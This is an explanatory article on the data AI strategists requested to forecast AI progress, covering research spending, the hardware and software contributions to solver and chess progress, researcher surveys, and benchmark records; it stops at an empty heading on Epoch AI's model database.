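# Historical data on AI progress, AI research spending and the ripple effects of technologies

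## What data did AI strategists ask for, and why?

AI strategists want records of how fast AI has improved and how much money, labour and computing power went into improving it, mostly for forecasting. They hope to estimate when much more capable AI will arrive and what will drive it, and then decide what is worth doing beforehand. Three kinds of data matter most to them: the rate of progress in each subfield of AI (such as computer vision or game playing), the amount spent on AI research in each decade since the 1960s, and a history of the "ripple effects" of earlier technologies, meaning an invention's later effects on other technologies, industries, work and politics.

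These figures are hard to produce because AI has no natural unit of output, as steel has tonnes, and no clear border with the rest of computer science. Even a count of AI researchers depends on how one defines the field.

### What AI strategy research is

The requests come from AI strategy research, the study of how advanced AI may develop and which actions now would improve the outcome. This field is separate from building AI systems and from the technical work of making them behave as their designers intend.

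Luke Muehlhauser wrote one of the early accounts of AI strategy while running the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that regarded AI as a threat to human survival and soon afterwards renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (2012) divided the available work into three kinds. Meta-work gathers money, skills and allies, which will be useful whatever the right plan turns out to be. Strategy work improves understanding of the problem by getting careful people to build models and predict what different interventions would do. Direct work acts on the problem itself, through technical research, politics or developing particular technologies. Muehlhauser admitted that these categories overlap. A group might raise public awareness to bring in funds, spend the funds on strategy work, and learn from that work that it should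 raise awareness of a different sort.

Strategy work is meant to tell people which direct work to do, but in 2012 it mostly couldn't. Muehlhauser listed proposals that contradicted each other, such as regulating AI and leaving it alone. One disagreement rested on a matter of fact. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt held that progress towards general AI was slow enough for ethical thinking to keep up, and that AI would be safest if it came sooner. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wanted safety research to speed up relative to research on making AI more capable. In principle, one could look up whether progress is slow, and compared with what.

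But strategists had little to look up. Muehlhauser complained that the big strategic questions had received scant written analysis, and that much of what existed was in blog posts, forum messages and mailing lists, with private vocabularies and few citations. He suggested, among other remedies, giving "chunks" of the research to helpers who need not be the main authors. Collecting historical data is well suited to being handed off in this way.

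He went on to publish a list of strategy studies he wanted someone to do, and he and Katja Grace, who later led the research project AI Impacts, wrote guides for people willing to take one on. Grace and Muehlhauser's *Project guide* on how an AI might gain influence over world affairs, for example, has a summary, a note on who should do the project, an explanation of why it matters, a numbered method, past work, journals that might publish the result and people to talk to. They say they have no strong reason to think their methods are the best ones. The same template would suit a data series, though that isn't the subject of this guide.

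MIRI itself was moving away from strategy research. In an October 2013 conversation (MIRI 2014), Muehlhauser said he had switched to technical research at the start of that year because it got more traction with academics and drew stronger thinkers, and because other groups had taken up strategy. The field grew elsewhere. BlueDot Impact's *AI strategy careers*, a much later guide for people entering the field, names two approaches that cover most of the data requests: monitoring current developments in areas relevant to AI, and examining history for analogues.

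### The three requests

A MIRI blog post by Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014) contains the clearest early request for data on AI spending. They wanted to know how much money, researcher time and computing it had taken, at various times in the past, to produce the progress seen so far. They wanted this partly for forecasting and partly to learn whether a few funders pay for most AI research, or a few groups produce most of it. If so, anyone who wants the whole field to worry more about long-term consequences would know whom to talk to. The data would fit naturally in a table by decade since the 1960s. Their post was a first attempt, which they called "quick and dirty", and it yielded a rough guess that AI made up about a tenth of computer science research.

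AI Impacts, which gathers evidence on when advanced AI might arrive, took up the same request the following year. Its *Possible Empirical Investigations* (2015) lists questions that might take fairly few resources to settle. Several concern inputs, including the past and present size of the AI field, with some adjustment for quality, and the ratio of spending on hardware to spending on researchers. Another is how the supply of mathematicians, scientists and engineers has changed, which could be compared with the rate of progress in their fields.

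Progress rates are also on that list. AI Impacts wanted someone to compare successive versions of programs for chess or SAT solving (deciding whether any assignment of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula) and work out how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from faster machines.

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, made the broader case for looking at progress subfield by subfield. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) starts from a common claim of the time, that the subfields were advancing quickly while generally intelligent, integrated systems were not. Brundage described a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, abilities such as vision and language in the middle and individual tasks at the bottom, and he wanted a model of how progress at one level relates to progress at another. His example is a customer service worker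 whose job needs both perception and language. One system that sees well and another that talks well can't replace the worker until someone combines the two abilities in one system, which may be hard. Separate progress rates are therefore useful, but a forecaster can't just average them.

The request for data on "ripple effects" is the least precise. The phrase has no agreed definition in this literature and no clear first use, so here it has its plain meaning of whatever a technology changes after people adopt it. A similar term in MIRI's discussions is "flow-through effects", the indirect and long-run results of doing something useful now. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy*, lists an earlier conversation on that subject with Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

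In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, from January 2014, Karnofsky said that people have a very bad track record of visualising where everything is going and a very good one of doing useful things. He thought some of those things turn out like the steam engine, which somebody builds because it is good and which later has consequences for a whole civilisation. Muehlhauser was more confident that people can know enough about the big risks to choose between them. Both positions depend on history, so a decent record of how the effects of past technologies spread, and of who foresaw them, would help to decide between the two.

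The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, came closest to turning the idea into a list of things to measure. Its paper *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which thanks Muehlhauser for his list of strategic projects, asks for the historical record of jobs displaced by machines in its section on the economic effects of automation. This includes the average rate of displacement and whether the losses clustered in time, by industry or by place. The paper also asks how long displaced workers took to find new jobs, whether displacement added to inequality, and how far ahead anyone can see that an industry is about to automate: 20 years, 10 years, 6 months or not at all. These questions cover only the ripple effects on the labour market, but they are specific enough for a historian to start work on.

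### Why calendar years mislead

Muehlhauser and Sinick argued that calendar years are less relevant to forecasting AI than what goes into the research. They were objecting to forecasts, which people often make, that use the number of decades the field has already taken to estimate how many more it will need. Everything else in the data requests follows from this objection.

AI progress comes from people and machines rather than from the passing of time, and the quantity of both has changed enormously. By Muehlhauser and Sinick's count, AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995. If papers were a fair measure of effort, a year at the end of that period would be worth more than sixty years at the start. A forecaster therefore needs an input measure, which tracks the money, researchers' time or computing power that goes into AI research. She also needs an output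 measure, covering the same years, of what AI systems can do or how cheaply they can do it. Dividing output by input gives an exchange rate, such as so much progress per million dollars. She then estimates how fast the input will grow and converts the result into a date.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose researchers score systems on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best score rises from 0 to 40 over ten years. Spending on the problem rises in even steps from $20 million in the first year to $60 million in the last. The total is $400 million, or $10 million per point. At that rate, the remaining 60 points would cost $600 million.

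Anna expects spending to stay at $60 million a year, so she predicts a perfect score in ten years. Ben expects it to grow by 20% a year. If spending in the latest year is *S* and it grows at a rate *g*, the total over the next *n* years is

*S* × (1 + *g*) × ((1 + *g*)^*n* − 1) / *g*

and with Ben's numbers this reaches $600 million in a little under five and a half years. Anna and Ben agree about everything that has happened so far. They disagree only about budgets, and it moves the date by almost half. A third forecaster who never looked at spending would see four points a year and predict fifteen years. And if funding shrank by 10% a year, all future spending put together would come to $540 million, and nobody would ever reach 100.

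The example's weak assumption is that every point costs the same, which there is no good reason to expect. If the later points are harder and cost $20 million each, Anna's forecast goes from ten years to twenty, while Ben's rises only to about eight because fast growth in funding offsets much of the error in the price. A forecaster in Ben's position can therefore be quite wrong about how research works and still predict a tolerable date, provided funding keeps growing.

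Plotting progress against time still has some merit. Brundage notes that rates of progress across a wide range of technologies often fit a simple exponential trend surprisingly well. One possible explanation is that the inputs were growing exponentially too. When effort grows by a steady percentage each year, accumulated effort soon grows by about the same percentage, so a chart of progress against time looks just like a chart against effort. The two charts differ only when the growth of effort speeds up or slows down. Researchers therefore can't separate the effect of money from the effect of time if their data cover only steady growth, which seems to be the best reason for wanting figures back to the 1960s and not just for the recent boom.

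Brundage also reports, from earlier reviews, that quantitative technology forecasts have generally done better than qualitative ones, and that predictions about AI from explicit models have generally done better than those from intuition. This is a reason to collect quantitative data, but it doesn't help decide which data to collect.

### What to count as input

Muehlhauser and Sinick named three candidates: funding, quality-adjusted researcher years and computing power.

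One can add up spending across countries and decades, but a dollar spent on salaries doesn't have the same effect as a dollar spent on computer chips, and the mix of the two changes over time. AI Impacts therefore asked about the ratio of hardware spending to spending on researchers.

A quality-adjusted researcher year is one year of one researcher's work, weighted by productivity, so a year's work by someone twice as productive as average counts as two. This matters because a field can double its headcount without doubling its useful work. Muehlhauser and Sinick pointed to signs that average productivity per researcher had been falling across science, and conceded that their own figures mostly measured the quantity of research, not its quality. AI Impacts suggested studying a few random samples of research in depth, perhaps with help from experts, and using the results to adjust the total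 for quality.

If researchers' productivity is measured by how much they advanced AI, dividing that advance by productivity-weighted years of research will always give the same amount of progress per weighted year. The weights therefore have to come from another measure, and the obvious ones have faults. Citations are the usual choice, but Muehlhauser and Sinick warn that some authors cite themselves excessively and that some journal editors press authors to cite the editors' own journals.

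Computing power is easier to define. The usual measure today is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI was among the first to monitor it systematically, and its *Making sense of AI* describes databases of training compute, AI hardware and AI investment. Training compute leaves out the computing power researchers use for experiments that never lead to a finished model.

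Muehlhauser and Sinick mention in a footnote that AI research also draws on theory from other fields, such as methods from statistics. AI budgets don't include the cost of developing those methods, so any figure for progress per dollar of AI spending will somewhat overstate how productive AI research was.

### What to count as output

The most common output measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of how benchmarks came to dominate AI, points out that benchmark scores capture a much narrower vision of scientific progress than older ways of judging research, but give feedback that is immediate, explicit and easy to interpret. That feedback makes benchmarks very attractive to someone assembling a time series. However, the series then tracks whatever researchers chose to score,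 which may not be what the forecaster cares about.

A score also means little without information about how it was achieved. Brundage preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural, since some questions concern the best result on an ordinary computer and others the best result on the world's largest cluster. He also wanted records of human help. His example is DQN, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned many Atari video games without anyone retuning it for each game. The same scores would have represented less progress if a graduate student had adjusted the program by hand every time.

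Much of the interest in outputs concerns algorithmic progress, which means getting better performance from the same computing power, or the same performance from less. The chess comparison that AI Impacts proposed is a way to isolate it. Any difference in performance between an old and a new program on the same machine is due to software, while any difference between an old and a new machine running the same program is due to hardware.

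The effects of better hardware and better software are hard to separate. As Brundage points out, some new algorithms are valuable because they let a system spread its work over many more processors, so the gain appears only when that hardware is available. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. A forecaster who credits those algorithms to software progress alone will underestimate the effect of a slowdown in chips. AI Impacts' *Research topic* page on hardware and software suggests that one might substitute for the other, so that crude software on a lot of hardware could match good software on less. As far as AI Impacts knew, this question had received almost no attention.

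### How the requests have changed

AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) repeats the request to separate the effects of hardware and software, this time as a project to work out how much each contributed to each year's improvement in a single area of AI. Forecasters could use the results to judge how closely their expectations for AI should follow their expectations for chips.

The same list contains a more ambitious proposal, for estimating the speed of an "intelligence explosion". Some researchers expect such an explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI, which then does research faster still. AI Impacts observed that every link in this loop already has a close analogue in which humans do the research. One could measure how much research effort adds to scientific progress, how much scientific progress adds to AI performance, and so on, then combine the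 results to estimate how fast the whole loop would run. Historical data on how much progress a given effort produces therefore helps to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, and also bears on how abruptly things would change afterwards.

Later agendas focus more on forecasting itself. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) used the Delphi method, which polls experts in rounds. One reader welcomed its concrete questions but thought that making progress on them would perhaps be harder, and someone replying for the authors agreed. People need records to check old forecasts as well as to make better ones, so *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to judge the outcome of questions where no source records what happened.

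The request for spending data has returned in a new form in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which proposes tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. Its measures include how researchers divide their time and the capital share of research spending, meaning the share spent on machines rather than people. The capital share is very close to the ratio that AI Impacts wanted in 2015. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* explains part of the demand for such measures. Forecasters have relied heavily on inputs such as computing power, data and energy because those are easy to measure, but they want to know how close AI is to doing the research itself. Automation also makes the researcher year, one of the original measures, less useful, because it captures less of the research effort as machines take over the work.

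## How fast did the separate subfields of AI and computing improve?

The rates differ so much that an average across subfields means little. For one kind of planning problem, better software alone doubled the speed of programs about once a year for two decades. Chess programs gained around 50 rating points a year for forty years from software and hardware improvements combined. For just under half of the problems in a large sample from algorithm textbooks, algorithms have improved little or not at all since the first solution.

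These figures come from performance records. The main alternative is to ask researchers how much their own subfield has progressed. Their answers in the early 2010s were much more pessimistic and now look wrong.

### Building a rate for one subfield

Measuring a rate of progress requires choosing a task, finding comparable results from different years, choosing a unit, and working out how much of the gain came from faster computers. Mixed integer programming (MIP) is about the easiest case. Solving a MIP problem means finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, where some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline assigns to each route.

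Companies have sold MIP solvers in numbered versions since around 1990, so testers can compare old and new versions on the same machine. Robert Bixby, who helped found the companies behind two of the main solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, collected such tests. According to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), the CPLEX test began with a library of 2,791 problems. The testers removed duplicates, many problems that were too easy and a few that were too hard, then ran versions from 1991 to 2007 on the remaining 1,852, apparently all on the same hardware.

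Solving time is the natural measure, and dividing one version's time by the next version's gives the speedup. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years, on a similar set of 1,892 problems and with fixed hardware. This is probably a slight underestimate, because testers stop a solver when it reaches a time limit. Weak old solvers reach the limit more often, so their recorded times are too short.

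*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on mixed-integer programming (MIP) solvers, gives a 780,000-fold speedup from software between 1991 and 2015 and about a 570,000-fold speedup from hardware between 1993 and 2015. Better software reduces the number of steps a program needs, and better hardware runs each step faster, so the two speedups multiply to around 450 billion.

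The two periods differ by two years, so it is fairer to compare yearly rates. A speedup of *F* over *t* years is a yearly factor of *F*^(1/*t*):

- Software: 780,000^(1/24) ≈ 1.76
- Hardware: 570,000^(1/22) ≈ 1.83

Software made solvers 76% faster each year, and hardware made them 83% faster. Because these factors multiply, their contributions should be compared using logarithms, and by that measure software contributed about 94% as much as hardware.

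Machines and algorithms also contributed about equally to progress in linear programming, the simpler problem without the whole-number requirement. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) cites Bixby's finding of a thousandfold speedup from machines and another thousandfold from algorithms between 1987 and 2001. Together, these gains would cut a year's computation to about half a minute.

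Mixed-integer programming (MIP) solvers improved unevenly, despite the steady averages. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a nearly tenfold gain from one version of a solver to the next, when the developers added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. More recent estimates are imprecise, even though MIP is one of the best-documented problems in computing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speedup since the early 2000s, from hardware and software together, between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

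### Splitting hardware from software

Few subfields have numbered commercial releases. For most tasks, researchers have only the best result of each year, achieved on whatever computer the winner used. Grace usually subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution from the overall progress.

Estimates of how much hardware contributed to progress in chess are very rough. Chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 100-point lead should score about 64% of the available game points. The folk estimate on chess forums was that doubling processor speed adds 60 Elo points. When the Swedish association that rates chess programs moved to faster machines in 2008, the average program gained 120 points, but the new machines also had more processors and a 64-bit operating system. After allowing for those differences, Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubling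 in speed. If speed doubles every two years, these estimates imply that hardware contributed between 0 and 30 of the 50 points that programs were gaining each year.

Running new software on old hardware is a better test of software progress. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* finds that Stockfish 8, a program rated at 3,400 points, would still reach about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop. It would match the world champion Garry Kasparov on a chip available in 1994, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him in 1997. Few results exist for old software on new hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a search of a large ratings list that found no old program on a modern machine. The list's entry for Fritz 5.32, from 1997, was measured on a Pentium 90.

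In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared the effects of hardware and software progress on SAT solving, the logic problem on AI Impacts' 2015 list. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80, so software progress had contributed at least as much as hardware progress.

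Old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 53 problems, and new solvers on the new machine solved an average of 191. New hardware alone added 27 problems and new software alone added 41, but the two together added 138. About half of the improvement therefore appears only when both are present, and there is no obvious way to divide that half between hardware and software. Measuring speed instead of counting solved problems might shrink this effect. The benefit of hardware also depends on the program. Twenty years of hardware improvement raised the 2003 solver siege from 37 problems to 93, but raised the 1996 solver Grasp only from 73 to 76.

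Experiments like this are rare partly because old software disappears. Fichte and colleagues wrote that looking for code from twenty years ago "feels like digging through a burnt library". The source code of siege, a successful solver of its day, seems to be lost, and they never got BerkMin, another successful solver, to run. They also warned that a different set of problems might give a different result.

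### Grace's six domains

Grace wrote her report as a visiting fellow at MIRI, which wanted evidence on how quickly AI might improve once AI systems do the research themselves. She described it as a collection of first glances at areas where improvement is easy to measure.

| Domain | Main sources | Rate of improvement | Hardware's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | Competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011 | 5–15% a year | Small, since the machines barely changed |
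| Chess and Go | Rating lists, tournaments, Go servers | Chess: about 50 Elo points a year. Go: about one stone a year | Roughly half, with very noisy estimates for chess |
| Factoring large numbers | Records since the 1970s | About 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulation | A 2004 report promoting large-scale simulation | Exponential growth in effective speed | Roughly half |
| Operations research | CPLEX and Gurobi tests, staff-scheduling benchmarks | MIP: speed doubled each year. Scheduling: irregular | None in the MIP rate |
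| Machine learning | Contests and published scores in speech, parsing, translation and vision | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | No estimate |

Her main finding is that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which means hardware accounted for about half to two-thirds of all progress. The finding rests mainly on chess, Go and the physics simulations, where she had estimates of the split.

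Other domains fall outside the 50 to 100% range. A computer that doubles in speed every two years cuts the time for a fixed task by 29% a year. MIP software improved about twice as fast as that, while SAT solvers improved by 10% a year, about a third of hardware's rate. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50 to 100% figure "with low confidence", and that caution seems right. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which extends this kind of estimate to newer systems, concludes from studies across computing that better algorithms often have the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years.

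SAT has the richest data in the report, with 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems. Grace looked at 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that came up in two consecutive competitions, and took the best time for each. These times fell by an average of 19% per year, with a fall of 13% per year between 2007 and 2009 and 36% per year between 2009 and 2011. For randomly generated problems, times fell by 12% per year for the quicker ones and 29% per year for the slower ones. The 5–15% in her summary is lower than several of these results.

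Solving speed improved faster on hard problems than on easy ones. It rose by 9% a year on problems that had taken under a second, and by 24% on those that had taken over 100 seconds. Some of that difference could be chance, because a problem that happened to take unusually long in one contest will probably take less time in the next.

Measured gains are much larger when someone picks the problems afterwards. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected examples to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. The time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 180,000-fold speedup. Most of that speedup came in the first two years, and the hardware used is unknown.

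The game data are more uneven. Until 2000, a Go contest, the Ing Cup, offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players when given a head start of a set number of stones. The smallest head start with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it did not change for three years. Chess progress was smoother, apart from a jump in 2008 that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes partly to new test machines.

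The record for factoring large numbers into primes rose from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222. However, the computing time used to set records also grew about ten-thousand-fold after 1990, so Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from better algorithms.

Machine learning appeared to improve the slowest. Reported accuracy at parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) was 60–77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and only 93.2% in 2008. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told one of Grace's helpers that a trivial method usually gets a fairly good score, moderate effort adds a bit more, and then "things get really tough". Grace included one sign of change, which was that Geoff Hinton's team reached 15% error in the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest when everyone else had about 25%. AI Impacts noted in 2017 that her figures don't cover what happened in machine learning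 after that.

Grace acknowledges weaknesses in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. The physics examples come from people who wanted funding for simulations and probably chose flattering cases, and MIP came to her attention because it had improved so much. Developers also care about things other than speed, such as generality and ease of maintenance. Almost all the data measure output rather than input, because even when a chess program has one author, nobody knows how many hours it took or how many of the ideas came from other people. In the online discussion of the launch post, one commenter suggested that the report had mostly started with the domains where data were easiest to get.

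### A census of algorithms

In 2010 the US President's science advisers wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" gains from processor speed in many areas. Their evidence was progress in linear programming. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that one example shows nothing about algorithms in general, and tried to survey all the important algorithms.

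One study used the syllabuses of 20 leading universities to choose 11 areas of computer science, then took one textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s. Some areas had no early textbooks, so the total was 57. The study assembled 113 algorithm families from these textbooks and 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items.

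Sherry and Thompson compared algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*, in the worst case, rather than by running them. One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about *n*³ steps. Later ones took *n*² and *n* log *n*, and a method from 1982 took *n*. For a list of a million numbers, going from *n*³ to *n* is a trillionfold improvement in five years. There has been no further progress and can't be much, because any method has to read the whole list.

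They turned each family's improvement into a yearly rate and compared it with a standard series for processor performance.

| Problem size (*n*) | Median family's improvement per year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problem sizes of about a trillion or more. The median is also not very typical, because most families fall into two clusters. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because someone found an algorithm whose number of steps doesn't grow exponentially with problem size. A forecaster who looked at only four or five algorithms could easily reach very different estimates depending on which ones they chose.

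Step counts of this kind leave out constant factors, so these improvements may not make programs faster in practice. The theoretically fastest methods for multiplying matrices have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented them. But when they reconstructed fuller step counts for 65% of the families, they found almost no general tendency for the constants to grow.

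A more serious limitation for AI is that Sherry and Thompson counted only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer. This excludes approximate methods, including most of machine learning. They also scored any change from one exponential-time method to another as no improvement. Every known SAT solver takes exponential time in the worst case, so the twenty years of progress that Fichte and colleagues measured would count as zero. Grace's rates are more relevant to AI because they are for problems people wanted to solve, though Sherry and Thompson's sample is much better.

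The data also show that progress slowed. Researchers improved 34% of existing algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. By then some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, and the easier discoveries may have run out. Researchers may also have moved to approximate methods, which the study left out, so the data may overstate the slowdown.

### Asking the researchers

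Robin Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* uses researchers' judgments instead of performance records. Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, returned to an AI conference in 2012. He asked people with twenty years in the field how far their subfield had come in that time, as a fraction of the distance from where it started to human-level ability. They roughly agreed with his own guess of 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. He kept asking people he met at other events until 2017.

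AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which its editors updated as answers came in, lists the results. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, and Francesca Rossi said 10% for constraint reasoning. Hanson also received estimates of 5% for early human vision, big data analysis and robotics, and Margaret Boden gave 5% without specifying a subfield. Three people said 1% or less, for computer-assisted training, robotic grasping and explanations that humans can understand. For language, Claire Cardie said 20% in 2013 and Henry Kautz said 10% in 2016. Boi Faltings and Kautz both said that constraint satisfaction had already reached human level twenty years earlier. Instead of giving a percentage, Peter Norvig said that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable.

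Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe many centuries. At a constant rate, if 5% of the distance takes 20 years, the whole distance takes 400, of which 380 remain. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this calculation to every answer and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so nobody could redefine the field around whatever had gone well. But he had only about fifteen answers, from people he happened to meet, and the result did not hold up in a larger sample. AI Impacts had put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016, and the same arithmetic on 107 answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020.

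Experience explains part of the gap. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, while answers from the eight with at least twenty years implied 142. The most likely reason is that progress had sped up, so the veterans' averages included some slow early decades. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress was accelerating. In Hanson's own survey, all four people who reported acceleration did so in 2014 or later.

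The same community's answers to other questions also gave reason for caution. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) noticed that researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years but reported covering only 5–10% of the distance in the last twenty. One explanation she considered was that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields or people who were hard to impress.

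Progress may also not be linear. Suppose that an ability must grow a thousandfold to reach human level, and that it doubles every five years. After twenty years it has grown sixteenfold and covered 1.5% of the distance. Hanson's arithmetic then gives a total of more than 1,300 years, but the ability reaches human level in fifty. His calculation also uses calendar years, which Muehlhauser and Sinick criticized. If researchers covered 5% of the distance while their computing power was growing quickly, the extrapolation assumes that computing power will keep growing at that rate for centuries.

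Hanson's forecast has fared badly. The most impressive demonstration he saw in 2012 was a program that wrote sentences about short videos, and human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true. Commercial AI models now routinely describe videos. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting world events), AI experts and the general public had all expected too little. Hanson's timeline was far slower than theirs. He did say "at current rates of progress", and the rates changed, but his forecast for centuries ahead isn't much use because that main assumption failed within a few years.

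### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's collection

By 2017 several people were keeping their own tables of AI results. Eckersley and Nasser, of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), tried to merge them in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), with support from the Open Philanthropy Project. Their sources included Grace's report, the Swedish chess ratings, Rodrigo Benenson's tables of computer vision results and a collection by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage.

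The project was an online notebook organised into problems, metrics and measurements. A problem was an important type of task, such as image classification. Each problem had metrics, usually scores on a particular test dataset, and each measurement recorded one system's score on a metric on one date. Labels marked whether a task can be done by most people, only by the very best people or organisations, or by nobody yet. The notebook covered games, vision, language, speech, music and science exams, with further headings for safety, fairness and privacy.

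The structure made gaps visible because it could list a problem without a metric. For instance, an entry under safety for knowing how to build general AI agents that behave as expected had no metric.

The project was active only during 2017, and the EFF now keeps the page as an archive. It most likely stopped for lack of labour. Eckersley and Nasser said datasets were missing because there were "a tiny number of us and this is a large task", and they hoped that a community, backed by a coalition of organisations, would take over the upkeep. The work was also fiddly because researchers post several versions of a paper, sometimes with different scores, and someone has to find out which version first reported a result. The team admitted that they hadn't checked this for roughly the first 100 measurements. Dozens of vision results from Benenson's tables were still waiting for import when the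 work stopped.

The notebook didn't track the speed or efficiency of training, which forecasters want to know. Even a complete version could have shown that scores were rising, but not whether better algorithms or more computing power had raised them.

### Which tasks have a record

Long records of progress exist mostly for subfields where a funder wanted them. As *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* recounts, the US government steered AI research from the late 1980s towards measurable tasks of military and commercial interest. Speech recognition, translation and face recognition therefore have official evaluations. Analogical reasoning, one of the subfields in Hanson's survey, has no comparable series in Grace's report or the EFF's notebook.

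Sponsors who pay to measure a field's progress often pay for its research too. Grace notes that annual US defence spending on biometrics, which includes face recognition, rose from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011. Fast progress in such a field partly reflects the funding, so the same rate wouldn't carry over to a neglected field. Grace also expected well-measured tasks to overstate the progress people care about because it is much easier to score speech recognition in one setting than to find out in how many settings it works.

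Percentage scores can understate progress because they flatten as they approach 100. Going from 50% to 55% accuracy removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them, though both are five-point gains. The 2012 ImageNet result was a gain of ten points and a 40% cut in errors. Grace observed that any progress that is slowing on one measure is accelerating on some other, so anyone claiming a slowdown needs a reason for choosing that measure. Changing the measure doesn't always make slow progress look fast, though. Errors in parsing fell by only about a third between 1992 and 2008.

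Benchmarks also become too easy as solvers improve. When Fichte and colleagues chose problems for comparing old and new SAT solvers, they rejected a set from the early 1990s because a modern solver finished almost all of it in less than a second per problem. Many recent problems were too large to run on the old machine. The team needed problems that were hard for the new solvers but possible for the old ones, just as the MIP testers had excluded problems that were too easy or too hard. Long-term comparisons therefore describe problems of medium difficulty and leave out tasks that went from impossible to possible, which may be the most important changes.

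In machine learning, researchers usually move on to a harder benchmark once systems do well on the old one. The old series stops, and the new one starts near the bottom of a different scale. Unless the same systems took both tests, the scores don't show how much ability separates the end of the old series from the start of the new one. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, had this problem every year because its questions changed. Eckersley and Nasser suggested giving each year's questions to the best programs from earlier years as well. Such overlap also makes it possible to join many short series into a combined index of AI capabilities.

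## How is AI progress measured on a common scale today?

Researchers mostly use three common scales. The first is the training compute that a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For language models, this probably falls several-fold each year, though published estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number. The third is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has found that this length doubles about every four months, but its tasks are too easy to measure the best models of 2026 well.

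Measuring each subfield separately made sense while each had its own programs, as in most of the domains Grace studied. A large language model translates, writes code, answers exam questions and proves theorems, and one training run can improve all of these abilities at once. Nobody can say how much of the run's cost went on translation, so a forecaster can no longer calculate translation progress per unit of input. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also reports that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, so a single benchmark provides only a short data series.

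### Epoch AI's database of models

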